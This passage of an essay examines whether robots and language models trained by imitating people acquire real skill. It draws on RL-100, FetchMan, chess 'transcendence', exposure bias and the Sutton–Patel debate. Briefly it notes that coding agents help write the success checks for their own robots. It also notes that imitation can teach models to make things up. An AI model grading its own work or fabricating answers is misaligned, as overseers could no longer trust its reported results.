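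More data doesn't seem to explain all of the gain. When Amin and colleagues used data from the T-shirts-and-shorts task to train a policy that mostly copied the better actions, the policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

### RL-100

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system from Shanghai that people first taught by steering the robots' arms, much as an adult might hold a child's hands and move them through a task. The paper compares the system to a baby who learns to walk under its parents' supervision and then improves alone. In July 2026 Infobae reported that the system had succeeded in all of 1,000 trials after learning as children do, by watching adults and then practicing, but the robots never watched anyone.

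RL-100 starts with cloning. The robot then makes many attempts, and between rounds the computer improves the policy using the stored results. A short period of live practice at the end deals with the rare failures that remain. For all but one task, a person pressed a key when an attempt succeeded. Success rates, mostly over 50 attempts each, were:

| Task | Cloned | After practice on stored attempts | After live practice |
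|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Folding a towel | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Unscrewing | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Placing an orange in a juicer | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Removing the orange | 76% | 86% | 100% |
| Folding a box | 48% | 96% | 100% |

Both the cloned and the practiced policies in the table used 3D measurements of the scene. Cloned policies that used ordinary camera images averaged only 45 percent. Over the whole project, people recorded 804 demonstrations in about 12.5 hours, and the robots made about 7,000 attempts in 85 hours.

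After practice, the robot succeeded at the block-pushing task 20 times in the time that the expert who had recorded its demonstrations took to succeed 17 times by remote control. A beginner managed 13. Remote control slows people down, so the result doesn't show that the robot could beat someone pushing the block by hand.

RL-100 also comes closer than most of these experiments to a proper test of disposition. Lei and colleagues trained the policies under normal conditions, then interfered with them by pulling on the towel, dragging the block away, and twisting against the unscrewing hand for up to four seconds. Success stayed between 90 and 100 percent. A policy that had practiced pouring nuts also succeeded in 90 percent of attempts with water. The clones may already have recovered fairly well before practice, so the same tests would have to be run on them to tell how much practice added.

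HIL-SERL, an earlier system, also lets people take over and correct the robot while it practices through reinforcement learning. According to Lei and colleagues, it achieved perfect success on several tasks, including some with two arms, but mostly on short tasks with restricted wrist movements.

### Robots that learned without human demonstrations

If robots can become equally competent without recordings of people, they don't need to inherit skill from people to reach that competence. Games are the clearest case. According to Understanding AI, Google DeepMind trained a program by self-play alone, and it became better at Go than the best human players. Unlike picking up a bowl in somebody's kitchen, however, Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner.

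In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The demonstrator was a computer program in a simulator. It read the exact positions of the bowl and the furniture, planned a path, and then went through four fixed phases: reach, descend, close, lift. The program produced 150,000 demonstrations, or about 650 hours of robot experience, in about 40 hours on a single graphics processor.

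A policy cloned from 5,000 of these demonstrations succeeded 40 percent of the time in simulation. Success rose to 67 percent with 50,000 demonstrations and stayed there with 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to an unrecorded internal counter that the program used to switch phases. The policy couldn't see the counter, so it had to infer from a single pair of images when to stop walking and start reaching, and it often reached too early and missed. As with the plug policy, DAgger wouldn't have helped much, because the new labels would also have depended on the counter.

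Practice raised success from 67 to 83 percent. The simulator let the policy try each situation eight times from an identical start, with small random differences in its actions. Each attempt's advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation over the eight attempts. If two of the eight succeed, each success scores about $+1.7$ and each failure about $-0.6$. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. After practice, the robot walked until the bowl was within reach and only then grasped. It had found a usable signal in its own observations for a decision that its demonstrator had based on something else.

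On a real robot in unfamiliar rooms, the cloned policy succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts and the practiced one in 22. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, although the practiced policy also did better in simulation, with 100 attempts each.

Human skill may still have entered indirectly, through the robot's walking but not its grasping. The policy only set the robot's walking speed and direction, while a separate pretrained controller, SONIC, kept it balanced and moved its legs. SONIC's developers describe it as motion tracking, which usually means learning to follow recorded human movement.

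Other projects have removed human demonstrations from at least one stage of training. Ai2, a research institute, trained its MolmoBot policies in simulation and used them on real robots without further training. It calls their performance competitive with $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, two models whose developers relied heavily on teleoperated recordings. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), a large AI model wrote programs that performed tasks in simulation, and training on their successful runs raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 0 to 53 percent. That policy had already learned other tasks from people.

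These results show that robots can acquire some manual competence without a human demonstrator, which doesn't rule out that policies trained on human demonstrations inherit some from people. The results also mostly concern picking things up. Rayyan and colleagues say that contact is harder to simulate than walking, and the case for doing without human demonstrators is presumably weaker for handling crumpled shirts than for handling bowls.

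### Inherited and earned skill

A policy that only imitates can do better than its demonstrations, although Lei and colleagues and Amin and colleagues both say it can't. Michie's pole balancer could outperform its trainer by leaving out erratic mistakes, and developers can speed up recordings before cloning them. But such a policy still depends on the operator having usually done the right thing somewhere in the recordings.

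A robot that practices can learn things about itself that the operator didn't know, such as that it can move faster than a person working through the rig. On box folding, RL-100's fastest policy took 832 steps, while a camera-based clone took 1,266. Steps count movements, so faster computing doesn't explain the difference, although the better 3D input may account for some of it. The robot's pace increasingly fits its own arms and grippers rather than the person's experience of the rig, so it seems to have acquired this part of its disposition through its own practice.

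How much a robot gained from practice depended on what it had copied, however, so the inherited and earned shares of its skill can't simply be added up. When Rayyan and colleagues gave two policies the same practice, the one cloned from 150,000 demonstrations gained 16 points, while the one cloned from only 5,000 hardly improved, peaking at 42 percent. They suggest that a weak policy too often fails in all eight attempts, which leaves no successes to compare with the failures. If every situation had offered a 40 percent chance of success, though, about 98 percent of the groups of eight attempts would have contained both. Their explanation therefore works only if the weak policy nearly always failed in some rooms and was reliable in others.

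The copied behavior also shapes what the robot practices. In the sleeve example, the demonstrations included both grips, and practice changed how often the robot used each. The same is probably true of the collar-up folds, since the policy sometimes folded the shirt correctly before it practiced. Much of the improvement from practice may come from choosing better among the copied movements.

For $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, it isn't obvious which network should be credited with acquiring skill through practice. After each round, the developers retrain the original pretrained model on all the data for the task. The network that dropped the shirts isn't trained further, and another network learns from the record of its mistakes. Physical Intelligence later trained $\pi_{0.7}$ partly on attempts by models that had practiced, so a newer model can inherit skill that an earlier one acquired through practice.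 This fits the gap-filling reading of DAgger, since the record of a learner's experience seems to provide much of the benefit we would expect from the experience itself.

RL-100's policy changed after its failures during training, and this practice moved it from something like habit toward skill by Ryle's standard. The version working in the shopping mall still did not meet his condition, because it no longer learned from each glass of juice.

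### Whether reward puts anything at stake

Unlike cloning, reinforcement learning trains a policy on its successes and failures, which makes it harder to answer whether the robot has any concern for the outcome. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. A robot that has practiced folding shirts, for example, grips the cuff because doing so led to folded shirts in earlier attempts, and it would have stopped if the results had been bad.

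An enactive philosopher would reply that the goal belongs to whoever presses the key. If that person rewarded spilling juice, the same algorithm would teach the robot to spill it just as thoroughly. No trainer can set a rabbit's needs in this way, since rewarding a rabbit for eating gravel would not make gravel nourish it.

Outside intervention can also change what an animal pursues. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever that delivered electric current to parts of their brains. The current did nothing to keep them alive, yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing mattered to those rats. So a trainer's ability to change what a robot pursues doesn't by itself prove that the robot has nothing at stake. The enactive philosopher could still say that the rats had needs of their own, which the experimenters exploited.

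A simpler reason for doubt about the robots in these trials is that reward ends when training does. It goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the network. If the reward was what gave the juice robot something at stake, it had nothing at stake during its seven hours in the mall. A defender could say that past reward is enough to give present movements a purpose, much as Millikan says that past pumping gives a heart its function. But a robot might act for a goal in this sense without the outcome mattering to it at all, so Butlin's minimal agency and the enactive view of concern can both be right.

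Practice can also remove traces of the operator's concern. Suppose the demonstrators who helped people into coats paused whenever someone winced, and the cloned policy learned to pause too. Developers then reward the robot for getting the coat on and deduct a point for every step. The pauses add steps without helping to get the coat on, so practice would tend to eliminate them. To keep the helpers' gentleness through practice, developers would have to include it in the reward, which cloning doesn't require.

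### What developers' reports leave open

A robot with a perfect score on a limited number of trials may still fail later. If it fails with probability $q$ each time, independently, its chance of succeeding 50 times in a row is $(1-q)^{50}$, which is still 5 percent when $q$ is about 0.058. So 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure roughly every 17 attempts. By the same calculation, RL-100's longest perfect run, 250 towels, is compatible with a failure about every 84 attempts. The total of 1,000 covers eight tasks and two versions of the policy, so it can't establish the reliability that 1,000 successes on a single task would.

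Amin and colleagues ran their espresso robot for 13 hours straight, but that doesn't mean it made every drink without help. If it had started a drink every 200 seconds and succeeded 90 percent of the time, it would have failed at about 23 of 234 attempts. Seven hours of serving juice without failure is a stronger claim, but the number of drinks matters more than the number of hours, since a robot in a quiet mall could spend much of the day waiting.

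Training also needs more human help than a video of the finished robot suggests. Amin and colleagues say their system relies on people to judge attempts, intervene and reset the scene. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, an attempt by Nvidia and two universities to automate this work. Coding agents set up the automatic resets and success checks, with some human feedback, and then improve the policies on eight real robots. Success rates reached as high as 99 percent, but someone else needs to verify the success checks because the agents help write them for their own robots.

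Developers also choose which results to publish. Rayyan and colleagues picked their best simulated policy using the same 100 situations they used to report its success, which probably inflates the score a little, though they disclose this. Company announcements can be much vaguer. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) claims that robots trained with no real-world data can "operate reliably for hours". A café owner deciding whether to leave such a robot alone would want to know how many drinks it made in those hours, how often someone had to step in, and whether that person stood beside it throughout.

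## The same argument about language models trained on human text

People also disagree about whether a language model gets any understanding from the human writing it learns to reproduce. Several of the arguments are nearly the same as those about robots, and there is far more evidence about language models to test them against.

### Writers as demonstrators

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and largest stage of training, it receives part of a text that somebody wrote and has to predict the next token. The objective is

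$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_{\theta}(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the training text, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. This is the formula for behavior cloning with the writer as the demonstrator. The text so far replaces the camera images, and the next token replaces the next movement. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), developers rely mostly on imitation both in pretraining and when they fine-tune a model on examples of good answers.

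Words and movements can come from the same policy. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes agents in a virtual world that learned to move and talk by cloning people. The recordings showed each instruction people typed, such as "lift the yellow duck on the table", arriving all at once. The researchers spread the words over successive time steps so that the agents had to produce only one at a time, and the agents performed better as a result.

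Writers' skill is deciding what to say, though. They don't spend their time predicting tokens, and people are surprisingly bad at it. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on web text and found that people did consistently worse than even quite small models. So training most directly develops a skill that the demonstrators lack. A teleoperator asked to guess a colleague's next 16 joint targets would presumably do badly too.

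Text also has unrecorded causes. Someone who writes that a composer was born in 1843 has usually looked it up, but the text contains only the date. A model trained on many such sentences may learn to state dates confidently whether or not it has learned the right ones. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that training a model to copy people's answers teaches it to make things up when those answers rely on knowledge it lacks. The policy that had to copy an operator's pushes on a plug lacked information in a similar way, because it could not sense when the plug had seated.

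### The octopus and the missing world

The best-known argument that text alone isn't enough to learn meaning is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B answers A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

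The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which is how B used to answer similar-looking messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

The argument behind the story is:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language.
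2. A system that trains only on text gets only the expressions.
3. The expressions don't contain enough information to work out the relation.
4. So the system can't learn meaning.

In the robot version of this argument, movements replace expressions, and what the operator was trying to achieve replaces meaning. Premise 2 is then weaker, because a cloned policy gets camera images of the shirt along with the movements. It still has no record of why the operator wanted the shirt folded, except perhaps a written instruction.

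Bender and Koller stress that the octopus gets away with its small talk because A, who receives its messages, assumes they make sense and interprets them accordingly. A robot folding a shirt gets no such help. If its grip is only roughly right, the sleeve slips out. A laundry robot that lacks something important should therefore fail sooner and more visibly than a chatbot. A robot that helps people into coats might get away with more, since the wearer could mistake an accidental pause for patience.

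Bender and Koller also gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, much of which was already in their training text. This makes premise 3 hard to accept as a prediction about performance, but it doesn't strictly refute the argument. The octopus overheard only two people, and current chatbots have also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so they fall outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model.

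In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) try to explain how a model's words could connect to the world. The patterns of language partly mirror the things people talk about. For example, after seeing the numerical codes for some colors, GPT-3 could produce reasonable codes for others. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think such a match is enough, because one can find some mapping between almost any two structures. They add that people learn many words from testimony. Most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, and a language model may be one more link in the chain of testimony.

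They also think a representation needs a standard by which it can be wrong. When a model is trained to predict the next token, the only standard is whether its output matches the text. When people rate a model's answers and prefer true ones, training on those ratings also gives the model the function of producing true statements, which it can fail to do.

Another of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments is much closer to the case of robots. In it, scientists fit millions of babies with implants that record everything they sense and every movement they make for life. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The recordings include everything that teleoperation logs leave out, including touch, but they point out that all of this data comes from other people's dealings with the world. The network would learn how sights, words and movements go together, but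 Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this alone would make its internal states *about* anything.

If they are right, adding touch sensors to a cloning rig may produce a more capable policy without giving its states any meaning. By contrast, a person who presses a key when the shirt ends up folded adds a standard of success beyond agreement with the recording. Practice would then contribute something that better recordings couldn't. Selecting only the successful episodes might have a similar effect, as Millikan's theory of inherited function implies.

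They argue that having a body isn't enough either. They discuss SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the robot's body didn't connect the model's words to apples.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this kind of grounding isn't evidence of understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what it achieves in that case. The objection seems fair, because a buyer who learned that a robot's internal states were about sleeves would still have to find out whether the robot could fold one.

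Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, criticize language models from the enactive point of view. They think claims about the models' linguistic abilities rest on two false assumptions, one of which is that data can capture a language completely. Written text leaves out tone of voice, pauses and gestures, much as a robot log leaves out touch. Engineers can reduce this gap by recording more.

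The other assumption is that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture. Birhane and McGann regard language as something people do together, with their bodies and with something at risk, which is close to calling it a form of skillful coping. If they are right, better recording wouldn't help, because there is no finished skill to record. Dreyfus could say the same about folding shirts. Their point about risk repeats the argument from stakes, and a model's fluency is no more evidence against that argument than a robot's dexterity is.

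*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which only gives probabilities for the next word, from the larger system that people talk to. A robot policy is also part of a larger system, which includes motor controllers and often a person standing nearby. Some of what looks like the policy's skill may come from the controllers or the person.

### Whether a movement can have a history

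*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". It also describes a student named Luke, who texts the same sentence after reading one mistaken line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

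Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Philosophers call the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head externalism.

The argument about language models is then:

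1. A word refers because of its history in a community of speakers, even if the speaker has never encountered the thing and has false beliefs about it.
2. The words a model learns from have such histories.
3. So if the model counts as part of the community, its words refer too.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Membership may require an intention to use words as others do. They set that requirement fairly low, since children use words successfully without being able to explain what reference is. They argue only about whether a model's words refer, which they distinguish from whether the model itself refers to something.

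Some movements also get their meaning from a history of use. A bow shows respect because people in certain places have long used it that way. If a robot copied a bow from its operators, the bow could plausibly mean what theirs did, even though the robot respected no one. The same goes for a salute, or for pointing at a chair to offer it to someone.

Gripping a sleeve is different, because a history of good grips can't keep the cloth from slipping if friction doesn't hold it. Mandelkern and Linzen also mention Hilary Putnam's example of people who can't tell an elm from a beech but still mean elms when they say "elm", because they defer to experts on which trees are elms. But in a task like fetching an elm branch from a wood, which most robot work resembles, deference wouldn't help unless they brought an expert along.

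Inherited reference is a good example of pedigree. Externalists think it is easy to acquire because it requires so little ability, so we can infer little from it about what else a copy may have acquired.

### Whether word-by-word writing must drift

During training, a language model predicts each token from text that a person wrote. When it generates text, each prediction depends on tokens it has already produced. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is the language version of distribution shift.

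In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it sets a basic limit on these models. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, independently of the others. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With one slip in a thousand tokens, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right less than 1 percent of the time.

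The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a slip. Suppose instead that once an answer has gone wrong, each further token has a probability $r$ of bringing it back, for instance because the model notices a contradiction and redoes a step. Over a long answer, the probability of being on course approaches

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.01$, this is about 91 percent, however long the answer gets. So the outcome depends largely on recovery, as it does for the toy car in a gust of wind.

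Long outputs from recent models fit the second formula better. During training, the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands while its answers became more accurate. The model sometimes stopped to reconsider an earlier step. Proofs are a severe test of drift because one bad step can ruin them, and in July 2025 an experimental version of Google DeepMind's Gemini wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

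These examples show that a system can write token by token without drifting, but not that copying alone would have been enough, because both models were also trained with reinforcement learning on text they had written themselves.

Theoretical results on copying alone are mixed. Foster and colleagues, whose guarantee for cloning does not weaken with sequence length, doubt that exposure bias is a fundamental limit. But their guarantee assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* shows that when it can't, next-token prediction can fail to find a useful model even though one is available. The data contains enough information to avoid error growth with length, but efficient algorithms can achieve only part of that improvement.

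The success of language models is weak evidence that robots won't drift. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can often produce exactly the one a writer would have chosen. A policy that outputs joint angles almost never matches the operator's exactly, so the growing errors that Simchowitz and colleagues studied remain a danger. A language model also has a perfect record of everything it has written, while a robot has to estimate from camera images where its last movement left the cloth.

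### Correcting the model's own text

On-policy distillation adapts the idea of DAgger to language. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a version of it in 2023. A small model, the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. One common objective is

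$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid w_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid w_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $w_{<t}$ is the student's text before position $t$, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. As in DAgger, the learner produces the situations and the expert supplies the better actions.

Two problems with using DAgger on robots mostly disappear with language models. The teacher doesn't have to feel a steering wheel respond, so labeling is as natural for it as writing. It can also work from exactly the text the student has, so its labels need not depend on a sensation or memory that the student lacks. But the teacher may give poor labels for a muddled paragraph that it would never have written.

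Developers can also get more out of the original demonstrations. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that tries to infer a reward function from the writers' choices, taking into account how each token affects later ones. The paper reports better performance and more varied text than plain cloning produces.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers goes further because it needs no demonstration of the solution. The model attempts a math problem, its final answer is compared with the correct one, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the model's success rate rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training.

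The first figure is more useful for judging imitation. Guessing would be right about once in a thousand attempts, so predicting text had already given the model some mathematical ability. The figure doesn't reflect only what people passed on, because web text by then also included the output of other models. The second figure is little help in judging imitation, as are the headline results of today's leading models, which all get reinforcement learning as well. Measuring what imitation alone can do requires results from models before that stage, and companies publish much less about those.

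What a model gains from practice may still depend heavily on what it copied. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The practiced models did better when each had a single attempt at a problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. Practice seemed mostly to make the models choose solutions they could already produce occasionally. This may not hold for other models or longer training, but it resembles the case of the robot that learned to favor the better of two grips it had copied.

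### Playing better than the players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested directly in *Transcendence* whether a pure imitator could outperform everyone it had learned from. They trained language models to predict the next character in text records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the result, without the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500.

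The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. The first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above the best players in their data, but the third didn't surpass the players in its data.

This happened only when the researchers lowered a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely choices. If the model gives move $i$ a probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

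$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the right move and the rest split evenly among three blunders. At temperature 1, the model copies these proportions and plays the right move 40 percent of the time. This rises to 57 percent at temperature 0.5 and to more than 99 percent at 0.1. Low temperature works like a majority vote, in which the move that players agree on beats mistakes that differ from player to player.

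Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 can't beat its best demonstrator, because its expected score is the average of the demonstrators' scores. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average. But the gain was much larger in some positions, presumably those where weak players tend to make game-losing mistakes.

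The paper attributes the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player who makes many random mistakes, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 isn't just random mistakes. Players at 1500 seem to share more of their errors, and a vote can't correct an error that most voters make. The clean-up effect in the early flight clones had the same limit.

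Zhang and colleagues say their result is evidence of removing errors, not of finding ideas no human expert could have had. Still, like Michie's pole balancer, the first two models did better than their source without any reward or practice.

Choosing the most common action should also work for some robot decisions, such as which corner of a shirt to take first. It is harder with continuous movements, because no two operators follow exactly the same path and there may be no single most common one. A majority vote could also keep a robot from moving, a danger that matters less in chess. In the study where a policy copied its operator's initial wait, a vote would have kept the arm frozen, because staying still was the most common action for most of that wait.

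### Goals and ghosts

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models trained by imitation lack a real goal, which he sees as a more basic problem than inaccuracy. In his view, predicting what a person would say doesn't aim at changing anything in the world, and the training text doesn't show what would have happened if the model had said something else. He also doubted that people learn mainly by imitation, since infants mostly try things and see what happens.

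Patel replied a week later in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He said that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other, and that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", in which each episode is one token long.

The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the model earns one point if it produces the writer's next token $w$ and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is $\pi_\theta(w)$, and

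$$\nabla \pi_\theta(w) = \pi_\theta(w)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(w)$$

The left side is the direction in which reinforcement learning would change the parameters. For a single prediction, cloning follows $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(w)$, which is the same direction with a different step size.

Even if predicting each token is treated as a complete episode, the model is rewarded for matching what the writer wrote. If the writer was trying to calm an angry customer, the model gets the same reward for matching a reply that made things worse. Sutton's complaint is about where the reward comes from and how far ahead it reaches, and one-token episodes address neither.

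Patel's more practical reply is stronger. He argues that imitation can help a model learn from real outcomes later, and compares human text to fossil fuels, which can be useful without being renewable. R1-Zero supports this, since there would have been no correct answers to reinforce if the model had never solved a problem. The humanoid robot results also support it, since the robot gained far more from practice when it had first copied more demonstrations.

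Sutton still credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, which would meet Ryle's condition that each performance should modify the next.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to Sutton in October 2025 by calling language models ghosts. Animals are born with much that evolution has given them, then learn by living. A language model starts by learning from what people have written, so it resembles people without having lived as they do. Karpathy meant to describe a different kind of intelligence, not to argue for giving up on it. He considers learning from text a crude, practical substitute for evolution.

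The image suits language models better than robots. A cloned policy acts through the same arms its operator used, so its outputs physically change the shirt. Only half of Sutton's complaint therefore applies to it, which is that cloning takes no account of the change.

### Where the parallel fails

The words a language model learns from have a history of public use, as Mandelkern and Linzen point out, and the model's sentences take the same form as a writer's, so anyone can read, copy or answer them. But a list of 16 joint targets is useful only on an arm with the right joints, and even then only with the cloth in roughly the right place. Language models' success with text is therefore weak evidence that a skill can pass from a person's body to a robot's.

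Writers also often give their reasons. A recipe may explain that the dough has to rest or it will tear, and a cook who knows this can tell when to skip the step. Textbooks, arguments and code comments contain a huge number of such explanations, so a model that copies writers practices producing reasons as well as conclusions. The explanations are incomplete; a published proof, for example, usually leaves out failed attempts. But when an operator shifts a grip, the log records the shift and not the reason for it. Developers could ask operators to explain their actions as they work, although much of skillful coping is hard to put into words, and talking might well interfere with it.

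There is also far more text than robot data. A language model may learn from trillions of words by millions of people, while the largest open robot dataset has a few thousand hours. Some of a cloned policy's failures may come from this shortage, and those failures would not be evidence about whether copying can pass on skill.

A robot's mistakes have physical consequences. If a chatbot makes an error halfway through a calculation, it can write that the last line was wrong and start again, and the wrong line does no harm. In the terms of DAgger's guarantee, the mistake is easy to recover from. Recovery is harder for a model that can delete files or send payments. When a robot is carrying a glass or pulling a sleeve over a sore shoulder, some mistakes are impossible to undo, so it needs to respond correctly before it makes one.
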